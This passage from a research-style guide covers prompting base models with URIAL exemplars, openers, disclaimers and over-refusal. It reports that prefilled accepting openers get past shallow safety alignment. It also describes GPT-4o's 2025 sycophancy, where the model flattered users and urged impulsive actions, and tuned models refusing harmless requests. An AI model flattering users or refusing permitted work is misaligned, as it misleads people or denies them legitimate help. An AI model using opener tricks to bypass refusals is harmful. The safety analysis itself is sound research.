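MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, so this result need not conflict with the finding that a preamble raises safety. Its questions cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and a model that handles malicious requests badly would not lose points for it. The two studies agree on ordinary quality. The middle column of the last table shows that the preamble did little for Llama-2 once the exemplars were included, and slightly hurt the smallest model.

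The preambles also differed. The one that Zhao and colleagues print describes an assistant that excels at many tasks and gives thorough, well-structured answers. It doesn't ban harmful content or permit the assistant to decline requests, although their description of the rules mentions harmlessness. They say they didn't study safety, so they didn't test this, but a safety test might have found little effect from this version anyway.

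Findings still differ on whether the preamble improves ordinary answers when there are no exemplars. Huang and colleagues found that it did, by about 0.46 points at 70B over the five ordinary aspects, and that it also improved safety. Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit. Their Mistral model may have had less to gain, because it scored 6.52 out of 10 on first questions with no prompt, compared with 6.99 for the full URIAL prompt.

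If the exemplars are good, the sentences about quality and manner are probably the safest to cut. For a small model, the sentences about limits and permission to decline are worth keeping, especially if none of the exemplars shows a refusal. A writer who is unsure can run the prompt with and without the preamble on ordinary and malicious questions and compare the scores for each set separately, because a single average would hide a trade-off like the one at 7B.

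### Whether newer base models need less of a preamble

Newer base models seem to need less help to act as assistants. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on MT-Bench's first questions with no prompt, close to the Mistral model's 6.52. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the unprompted Llama-2 base models scored 2.75 at 7B and 4.05 at 70B. But Zhao and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This suppresses repetition, one of the most common faults of base models, and they found that such settings strongly affect an unprompted model's score. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

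One possible cause is that newer models have already been trained on conversations with chatbots. Web text collected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 probably contains many of them, and a model trained on thousands of such transcripts might recognise a chat from a pair of headings. Better pretraining in general would also raise the scores, so the cause remains an open question. A proper test would have to train the same model with and without the transcripts.

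*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal state of tuned models that corresponds to their usual assistant character. The researchers took this direction from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, pushed the matching base models along it, and had them complete sentences in which a speaker describes itself. The completions tended to describe helpful kinds of people, and mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose became rarer. The researchers conclude that the assistant character draws mainly on helpful, harmless human characters that the base model already has, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI.

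If that holds for other models, "helpful, respectful and honest" may have more effect in a preamble than "AI assistant", because the base model's training text includes many people who fit the first description. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't involve preambles, but it would be easy to test by describing the assistant as a knowledgeable human adviser instead. With that description, though, the model might claim to be a person.

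Tuning also seems to do more than pick out a character. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* reports that tuned models lean towards harmless content in their predictions. If the assistant were only a character, this bias should appear only on the assistant's turns, but it also appeared on the user's turns in most of the tuned models and settings tested. A prompted assistant may therefore differ from a tuned one even when their answers look alike.

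Developers could also train the character into the model during pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from written guidelines for the assistant's values. A generator model uses them to write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents, and the researchers insert each reflection into its document after a special marker. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection, so its training data includes the same character throughout pretraining. The researchers still rely on later training to attach this character to the assistant. Whether a preamble could do this instead, perhaps by using the same marker, is untested.

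## Choosing how the answers open

The preamble makes an assistant's reply likely to come next. The opener is the first thing the assistant writes, and it limits what can sensibly follow, because a language model doesn't revise what it has already written.

### How the first words shape the rest

Suppose a model answers a question x with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

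P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A good answer can be improbable only because its first few tokens are unlikely. This is often the case for base models, since the token-shift study found that they differ most from tuned models in the opening words. Once an opener commits to answering, the later tokens can be likely without any further help.

A few words can be enough to get a base model to answer a question. One wrote a fluent answer after the opening "Thank you for asking! The". People thank someone for asking only when they have just received a question, so the text is unlikely to turn into an exam paper or another list of queries. "The" then starts a statement about the subject. Lin and colleagues offered this as an illustration and didn't score answers written this way, so it doesn't show how often such an opener is enough.

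An early token can also commit a model to a mistake. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base Mistral-7B answered correctly with URIAL, but the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct began with "No" and added that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning made the model forget the fact, but it may have retained the fact, since the sentence after "No" was almost bound to agree with it. Starting the tuned model's answer with "Yes," and seeing which name it then wrote would help settle this.

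### Four kinds of opener

Assistants' openers do four different jobs, often within one sentence.

| Kind | Example | Likely effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hello!" | A reply to a person, which may help or refuse |
| Acceptance | "Absolutely", "Of course" | An answer to the request |
| Restatement | "below are some of the most common types of renewable energy sources" | An answer on that subject, in the announced format |
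| Praise | "Great question" | A friendly answer, perhaps one that agrees too easily |

The first three examples come from URIAL's renewable-energy answer, except "Of course", which comes from the token-shift study, as does "Great question". None of URIAL's three exemplars praises the question. "Thank you for asking" is polite about the question without judging it, so it falls between a greeting and praise.

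Restating the question probably shapes the answer more than any other opener. The detective exemplar restates its question, adds the condition that interrogations must stay within the law, and then lists lawful techniques. But the model may also restate a false premise. If a user asks for four proven benefits of a useless treatment, an answer that begins "Here are four proven benefits" is wrong from the start. A writer who expects such questions could add an exemplar whose opener corrects the premise.

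Base models don't copy the openers word for word. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B began its murder-mystery answer with "Hey there!", and Mistral-7B didn't greet the user in its answer about Facebook. Models can also keep greeting the user after the first turn. In a four-turn conversation about a cocktail, Llama-2-7B began three of its four answers with "Hello!", including the last. Every URIAL exemplar is the first exchange of a conversation, and the method handles later turns by adding the earlier ones to the prompt as further exemplars, which reinforces the pattern. An exemplar that includes a follow-up question, answered without a greeting, would probably fix this.

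### Warmth without acceptance

An opener can be warm or plain whether it accepts or refuses the request. Lin and colleagues give an example of each combination, if you count the plain answers they chose not to use.

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | "Solar energy, wind energy, …" | "Hello! Absolutely, below are…" |
| Declines | "Sorry, I cannot answer this." | "Hi! I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist…" |

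The warm refusal opens with "I'm sorry to hear that", which could lead to advice or to a refusal, and only becomes a refusal at "However, I cannot". If every warm opener in the prompt led to help, the model might treat warmth as a sign that help comes next. Including a warm refusal among the exemplars removes that pattern.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends, in base models, on the words that actually decline a request. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave the models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, supplied the first words of each answer and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was harmful.

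| Words supplied at the start | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Gemma-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When answers opened with the apology alone, about one in seven was harmful. With "but I cannot" added, the base models were about as safe as their tuned versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without a supplied opening. Qi and colleagues explain that ordinary text rarely refuses help and then immediately gives it, so base models learn this pattern in pretraining. The test measured only harm, so an incoherent answer after "I cannot" would also have counted as safe.

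### Shallow safety alignment

If a few opening words are enough to make a base model safe, safety training can produce a model that passes ordinary tests by making those words more likely and changing little else. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they found signs of it in two tuned models. On the harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". They also compared how the tuned and base models predicted each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

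The arithmetic is simple. Split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at 1, and the model would complete the harmful answer whenever it got past the first token. Safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens can therefore fail when an answer begins with acceptance.

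Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers for fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers. Once the model refuses from the first word, it almost never produces an answer that starts badly, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

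Two later papers look for the cause in how these models learn. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, are concentrated on the early tokens, leaving later positions only partly trained. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to a model's tendency to continue an answer in the way it began. Correcting the first tokens makes the rest follow, so training does little to change the later ones. The same tendency can keep a harmful answer going. Restyled exemplars also rely on it, since they work partly by starting the answer well.

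### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tried to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover. They built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that interrupts it. Half the time they set k to 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100. The training minimised

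−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h),

so it rewarded the model for the refusal and never for the harmful words before it. They mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its general behaviour the same.

Before this training, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens were already harmful, and 57.0% of the time after 40 such tokens. The training cut these figures to 2.8% and 4.5%. In tests with two other kinds of attack, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% where the training helped least and from 84.3% to 1.0% where it helped most. Helpfulness dropped slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the harmful openings in the first test were 5 to 40 tokens long, well within the range of the training examples, so the test gives little evidence about harm that appears much later. The trained model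 also remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than before.

A prompt writer can't use this method in an example answer. Fine-tuning can leave the harmful words out of the loss and train only on the refusal, but a base model imitates the whole example, so an answer that begins with harmful words and then refuses would also show the model how to begin that way.

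The same researchers tried to protect the opening tokens when someone later fine-tunes a safe model for another purpose. Harmless data can cause damage here. After ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues multiplied the training signal at each token position t by a weight:

w = 2σ(βΔ), where Δ = log P_original(y) − log P_new(y)

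Here y is the token at that position in the training data, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method limits change at that position. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When training has made a token ten times more likely, its weight is about 0.02 if β is 2 and about 0.89 if β is 0.1. The model can change its later text freely, while its first words stay nearly fixed.

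With this constraint, 3.2% of answers were harmful after the summary training, and the model scored 50.1 on summaries, against 51.7 without the constraint. On school maths, the Llama model lost more, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while Gemma lost nothing. Protecting the opening words kept most of the safety, which is further evidence that the original training had put the safety in those words.

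### Work since 2024

Recent papers have tried several ways to extend safety beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model in stages and compares this with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The comparison measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training across three models. The researchers link the stronger suppression to better resistance when an answer has already begun badly.

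*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that tuned models recognise harm further into an answer than their output shows. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones far better from the model's internal state at that marker than at the latest token of the answer, and the signal grew stronger as the answer went on. The marker probably matters because tuning has trained the model to choose its response there. A base model has had no such training on URIAL's "# Answer:" heading, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from the heading.

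*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that deeper training is helpful but incomplete, and that a model should also learn to break off a harmful continuation wherever it begins. It proposes adversarial training for this but doesn't claim that it is a finished defence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the request, commit to a decision, and only then reply. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so an early commitment still strongly influenced the text that followed. The paper also reports that the training made the reply itself safer.

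All of this work concerns models with safety training. A base model with a URIAL prompt has none, and its refusals depend entirely on the text it is continuing. Its safety is therefore probably at least as sensitive to the opening as a tuned model's, although these studies didn't test this with URIAL prompts.

### Writing the opener for the model

Exemplars make a certain opener likely, but the model still writes it. A prompt writer can also type the first words of the answer and have the model continue from there, which developers call prefilling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response* as a powerful way to skip introductions, enforce a format or keep a character consistent, though it wasn't available with the models' extended thinking mode. Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could also use prefilling to get round refusals.

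Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Its *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, doesn't support prefilled answers, and that prefilling can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the change applies from the Claude 4.6 models onwards, because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the old uses of prefilling, but doesn't present the change as a safety measure. Earlier models still accept prefilled answers, and developers can still place example answers elsewhere in the conversation.

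A writer who runs an open base model controls all the text and faces no such limit. But a fixed opener comes before every answer. "Absolutely, below are" commits the model to helping before the writer knows what the user will ask, while "Hello!" leaves it free to refuse. For a public assistant, it is safer to type at most a neutral greeting and let the example answers encourage the model to open by agreeing to help.

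### The cost of praise

URIAL's exemplars leave out praise, and an incident at OpenAI in 2025 is a good reason to do so. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

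OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

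A prompt writer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by choosing openers for their immediate appeal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. An LLM judge may have similar quirks. Lin and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to reward an engaging, human-like tone but didn't ask it to mark down flattery.

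Opening with praise may make a model more likely to agree with its user, because early tokens condition later ones. This is especially a concern when the praise is for a plan or a belief, since an answer that begins "What a great idea" is unlikely to go on to list serious objections. Praise for a question seems less risky but adds no information. The GPT-4o case doesn't prove that openers like "Great question" cause agreement, because the fault came from training and affected whole answers.

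OpenAI says that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company planned to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from it. Anthropic suggests instructing models to "respond directly without preamble" and to avoid phrases such as "Here is…". That instruction is aimed at introductions in general rather than flattery, and it would remove much of the restatement that URIAL adds on purpose. In a base model's prompt, a ban on "Great question" could backfire by putting the phrase into the text that the model is continuing. It is probably better to write exemplars that don't use it.

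### Testing the opener alone

Qi and colleagues changed only the first words of the answers, which comes close to isolating the opener, but they studied refusals and measured harm. In the main restyling experiments, Lin and colleagues varied the number and choice of exemplars, and the "human" style of Hua and colleagues changed the tone of the whole answer, so neither shows how much of the gain comes from a greeting, an acceptance or a restatement.

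A direct test would change only the exemplars' openers, with one version for each kind of opener and one with none. Ordinary and harmful questions would need separate scores, since an accepting opener might improve answers to ordinary questions but worsen answers to harmful ones. The ordinary set should include some questions with false premises and some bad plans, because restatement and praise are most likely to do harm there.

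## Adding safety disclaimers without causing needless hedging

Writers add safety warnings to example answers so that the model will handle risky requests carefully, but a base model copies patterns and may add the same kind of warning to a recipe. This section first distinguishes four terms that many tests combine.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A sentence that warns, limits responsibility, or reminds the user of law, ethics or safety | "Never leave the fryer unattended", in an answer about deep-frying a turkey |
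| Hedging | A warning or qualification that the question did not call for | Advice to see a doctor at the end of a soup recipe |
| Refusal | Declining to do what the user asked | "I cannot assist with that request", in URIAL's answer about torturing a friend |
| Over-refusal | Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one | Declining to explain how to kill a Python process |

The Python example comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which points out that the question contains both "kill" and "how to kill a python". The turkey warning comes from Hua and colleagues' restyling prompt. It is useful there because hot oil can start a fire, but it would be hedging in an answer about boiling an egg.

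Some researchers use "hedging" more broadly. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, all of which a good answer to a disputed question may need. The table counts them only when they are unneeded.

One answer can have several of these faults. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary refusals and then asked it how to blow up a balloon. The model declined, then advised the user to "use caution when handling balloons".

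### Where URIAL puts its warnings

Two of URIAL's three example answers end with a warning. The torture answer ends with a reminder about violence, and the detective answer ends with "Remember, it's always imperative to respect the suspect's rights". The renewable-energy answer has no warning.

The detective answer is the more likely source of hedging because it answers a legitimate question in full and then warns the user. The warning is appropriate, since a detective who uses coercion breaks the law. But the answer exposes the base model to a more general pattern, in which a complete, friendly answer ends with a sentence that starts with "Remember".

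The sample answers that Lin and colleagues print suggest that a model can copy this pattern without the caution. In the conversation about a Bloody Mary, Llama-2-7B was asked how to make the cocktail more special and ended its list with "Remember, the key is to experiment and find what works best for you." Asked to name the drink, it ended with "Remember, these are just suggestions." These endings are mild padding rather than needless caution, and none of its four answers warned about alcohol. URIAL's answers about Facebook's name and the murder mystery contain no warning either. Six answers are far too few to estimate a rate, and Lin and colleagues chose them to illustrate other points.

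### What a refusal in the exemplars buys

The clearest evidence on safety exemplars comes from Hua and colleagues, who compared sets of three exemplars with and without a response to a harmful request. The table gives safety scores from 1 to 5 on just-eval-instruct, assigned by GPT-4o.

| Prompt | Answer to a harmful request | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, three factual exemplars | None | 2.81 | 4.13 | 1.79 |
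| RIDE, two factual and one safety exemplar | Combined style | 4.17 | 4.50 | 2.44 |
| RIDE, two factual and one safety exemplar | Refusal style | 4.45 | 4.89 | 2.69 |
| URIAL | Handwritten refusal | 4.42 | 4.89 | 2.70 |

Replacing one factual example with a refusal raised the score by 1.64 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.90 on OLMo-7B and 0.76 on Mistral-7B. Even then, OLMo-7B scored below 3, so including a refusal doesn't guarantee a safe model.

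Restyling the refusals added little. Across the 20 safety candidates, the average value impact on safety was 1.93 for the original answers and 2.19 for the refusal style, so the originals provided almost nine-tenths of the gain. For example, the original answer to the request for insults about a classmate declined, explained the harm of online bullying and suggested talking to a teacher or counsellor. A reasoned refusal of this kind seems to provide most of the safety gain.

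Other kinds of restyling removed most of the gain. The same candidates had a value impact on safety of 0.31 in the combined style, 0.29 in the human style, 0.11 in the lengthy style and 0.04 in the three-part style. Hua and colleagues don't explain the drop. GPT-4o may sometimes have dropped the refusal when told to announce a list and fill it in. The combined-style answer that their search selected kept its refusal, and the set containing it scored 4.17 on Llama-2-7B.

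The simple prompt made from top-ranked exemplars fits this account less well. It included an exemplar from the safety candidates, yet it scored only 2.55 on Llama-2-7B, below the RIDE set that had no safety exemplar. One reason may be that the ranking averaged all six aspects, so the top safety candidate may not have contained a clear refusal. Taking a question from a safety dataset is therefore not enough, and the writer should check that the answer declines the request.

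The eight-exemplar URIAL prompt, which made Llama-2-7B safer but worse on every other aspect, is harder to interpret. Safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while helpfulness fell from 4.22 to 4.08 and depth from 3.88 to 3.68. But only one of the five added exemplars was about safety, so the gain could come from the extra refusal or from having more examples of any kind, and the losses have the same ambiguity. A clean test would add the safety exemplar alone. (Lin and colleagues used ChatGPT as the safety judge, which may be why URIAL scores 4.29 in their test and 4.42 in the table above.)

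A larger model may not need a refusal exemplar. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 on safety with a bare question template and 4.88 with URIAL's preamble and only the renewable-energy exemplar, which contains neither a refusal nor a warning. Using all three exemplars raised the score to 4.96. Most of the gain over the bare template probably came from the preamble, since Huang and colleagues found that the preamble alone prevented most harmful answers at this size. For a strong base model, the warnings in the exemplars can therefore add very little safety, and a small risk of hedging may outweigh that benefit.

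### Why the safety scores miss needless caution

The safety score in just-eval-instruct covers only the 200 malicious instructions. Lin and colleagues tell the judge in their prompt that the query is malicious, and they reserve the top score of 5 for an answer that "redirects or refrains from harmful details". A model that refused every request would therefore get the top score. The 800 ordinary questions have no score for safety or excessive caution.

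Llama-2-70B-chat scored a perfect 5.00 on safety, but it refused a harmless request for a murder mystery twist, saying that murder mysteries may cause "harm or discomfort", and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. GPT-4 gave the refusal 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, so the helpfulness score can reveal over-refusal if the test contains enough questions of this kind.

Needless hedging is harder to detect from a judge's scores. The judge's instructions define helpfulness as addressing the query and depth as giving detail, so a complete answer with a pointless warning at the end could score as well as one without it. The judge might even treat the warning as a sign of thoroughness.

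Safety scores on harmless questions can't measure needless hedging, because a harmless answer is equally safe with or without a warning. On AlpacaEval, Hua and colleagues got nearly identical safety scores for URIAL and all three RIDE sets. The scores were 4.87 to 4.89 on Llama-2-7B, 4.94 for all four on Mistral-7B, and 4.79 or 4.80 on OLMo-7B. They conclude that the benchmark barely distinguishes the methods' safety.

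*Safe Transformer* (2026) shows that a model can refuse almost all unsafe prompts and still fail to answer most safe ones. The model has an internal switch that marks each request as safe or unsafe. When it set the switch itself, it refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of safe ones. When the researchers fixed the switch at "safe", it answered 95.2% of safe prompts but refused only 39.0% of unsafe ones. Either rate alone would be misleading, which is why *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses over-refusal and harmful compliance together.

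### Tests that use harmless requests

The figures for *Safe Transformer* come from *XSTest* (2023), the usual test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording, so a model that reacts to single words will fail on one group or the other. In the original study, Llama 2 with its first configuration refused 38% of the safe prompts fully and another 21.6% partly.

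The same study also tested a system prompt containing safety guardrails. Without it, a Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of the 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 0.8%. With it, the model fully refused 9.6% and partly refused 9.2%. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), adding a safety prompt to a model that the researchers had not yet tuned raised its refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised its refusals of safe prompts from 13.2% to 24.0%. Both experiments used chat models, so they don't show how much URIAL's preamble would change a base model, but they suggest that a writer should test the preamble's safety sentences on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

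Later tests use more prompts and longer conversations. OR-Bench also consists of harmless requests with risky wording, and its Hard-1K subset collects difficult cases. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, which has 340 safe prompts of 12 types, and a multi-turn version. In one example, a model helping with language learning follows the earlier instructions and then refuses a safe one. URIAL may be particularly prone to such refusals, because one mistaken refusal early in a conversation becomes another example for the base model to copy.

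Some studies also separate partial refusals from full ones, which gets closer to hedging. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports these results on Hard-1K:

| Model | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning for safety | 59.13% | 0.98% | 39.88% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% |

The median response length was 2,787 characters for full compliance, 2,227 for a partial refusal and 48 for a full refusal. Partial refusals can therefore be long, and the researchers note that they may still answer a harmless reading of the question. Counting them as failures would make UpSafe°C look nearly as cautious as the fine-tuned model.

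None of the three categories measures needless warnings. A model that explains how to kill a Python process and then adds a paragraph on the value of life has complied in full, so an ordinary over-refusal test would presumably count its answer as a success.

### Separating the refusal from its reason

Kim and Kim come closest to testing which cautious sentences cause the trouble. They split a typical response to a harmful request into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They then added two safety exemplars to a three-exemplar version of the URIAL prompt, writing them with only the refusal, only the reason, or both.

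They ran the prompts on two base models and measured how many requests each model answered. The harmless requests came from XSTest and OKTest, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Model and form of the added exemplars | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | 58% | 65% | 6% | 1% |
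| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 81% | 84% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 52% | 65% | 4% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal only | 52% | 53% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 72% | 68% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 49% | 48% | 0% | 4% |

Compared with exemplars containing both a stock refusal and a reason, exemplars with only the reason raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered by 29 points for Llama and 23 for Mistral, while safety on harmful requests fell by at most three points. The judge, a larger Llama model, did not count partial refusals or overly cautious answers as compliance, so the improvement may include some reduction in hedging, but the figures don't separate this from the reduction in outright refusals. The study also compares the three forms only with each other, so the results don't show whether plain URIAL, without the two extra exemplars,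 would have refused even fewer harmless requests.

This finding seems to conflict with that of Qi and colleagues, who made base models much safer by starting the answer with "I cannot", but the experiments differ. Qi and colleagues put the refusal in every answer, even when the model would otherwise have helped. Kim and Kim left refusal up to the model, and an exemplar's reason, such as that the act is illegal and dangerous, was apparently enough for it to identify which requests to avoid. They reported jailbreak tests only for fine-tuned models, not for the in-context version. In those tests, the reason-only form was about as safe as the full one.

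Their fine-tuning experiments help explain why the refusal causes harm. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the form of the safety answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless XSTest requests answered was:

- 39% with a refusal at the start and a reason after it;
- 58% with the refusal in the middle of the reason, and 60% with it at the end;
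- 71% with the reason alone;
- 80% when the reason named the action the user had asked about.

A fixed opener caused similar harm even when it was polite. Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason-only safety answer, and the share fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase doesn't mention safety, but it opened every safety answer in this data, so the model may have learned to link a few surface features of a question with one standard response. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised the figure only from 39% to 55%.

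In another experiment, they added the refusal only to training answers whose question contained a particular word. Models trained this way answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. The share answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". The evidence is weaker for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% in the four models trained with the refusal attached to another word.

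URIAL's refusal has the features that did worst here. It comes near the start, and "I cannot assist with that request" doesn't name the action. A writer could instead begin with the reason, such as that hurting the friend would be a crime and wouldn't bring the money back, and then suggest what to do. This keeps the warmth and the advice but gives the model less of a formula to copy. The change is worth testing on harmful requests first, particularly with a small base model, because the three-point drop Kim and Kim saw on MaliciousInstruct could be larger elsewhere.

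Their study varied the answers to harmful requests but not the closing warnings on answers to harmless ones, such as the reminder in URIAL's detective answer. It therefore doesn't show whether such warnings lead the model to add similar ones to other answers.

### Whether disclaimers serve the user

Using fewer warnings is an improvement only if users don't need the ones left out. The case for keeping warnings seems strongest in medicine, where chat models have nearly stopped using them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

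They counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model is not a licensed professional and that its answer is no substitute for medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, so a model could have dropped the disclaimer and still told every patient to see a doctor. The figures show that one kind of stock sentence disappeared, which is less alarming than a fall in all medical caution.

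Even when disclaimers were common, their frequency varied widely by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2022 model, included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 13.7% of those on emergencies and 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Yet a wrong answer about a drug interaction can be just as dangerous as one about mood. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may focus on emotionally sensitive subjects. Disclaimers give users little guidance when they depend on how sensitive the subject is rather than how dangerous a wrong answer would be.

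They also tested medical images and report that the share of outputs with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Averaging Gemini's results with those of the three other 2025 models would give roughly 10%. The reported decline in disclaimers on answers to questions doesn't have this problem.

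Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. They argue that users may mistake fluent text for a clinician's advice. This is plausible, but they measured how often disclaimers appear, not what readers do with them. Without a trial comparing users who see a disclaimer with users who don't, it is unclear whether the disclaimers that models have dropped protected anyone. Readers may also learn to skip a disclaimer that appears in every answer.

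A warning can help a reader only if it appears more often when something is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured this for expressions of doubt, which differ from safety warnings but raise the same question. Models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for the rest, so doubt was only a weak sign of error.

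A copied warning is worse because it doesn't help the reader judge whether an answer is right. The ratio of 24.7% to 11.1% is about 2.2, so a hedge roughly doubles the odds that the answer is wrong. If a model learned from its exemplars to end every answer with the same caution, the share with a hedge would be 100% for both right and wrong answers, and the ratio would be 1.

Pointing out a missing detail would sometimes be more useful than giving a general warning. In the same study, models usually guessed when a question left out a necessary detail. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) first stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. An exemplar could pair a question that lacks a date or country with an answer that begins by naming the one it assumes.

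*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's shift away from treating safety as a choice between helping and refusing. Its "output-centric" safety training focuses on whether the model's answer is safe rather than whether the user's request is acceptable, so a partly risky question can get a partial or general answer. URIAL's detective exemplar does something similar by giving lawful techniques and leaving out coercive ones. Its six items would still be safe without the closing reminder, so the reminder is worth including only if it gives the user useful information.

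A warning is worth including in an example answer when it covers a danger that the question raises and something the reader can do about it, as the turkey answer does with the fryer and the fire extinguisher. A sentence that could follow any answer, such as a reminder to be responsible, is better left out. The set should also include at least one harmless question answered without a warning, and perhaps one that sounds dangerous but isn't, answered directly.

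### A test for the effect of closing warnings

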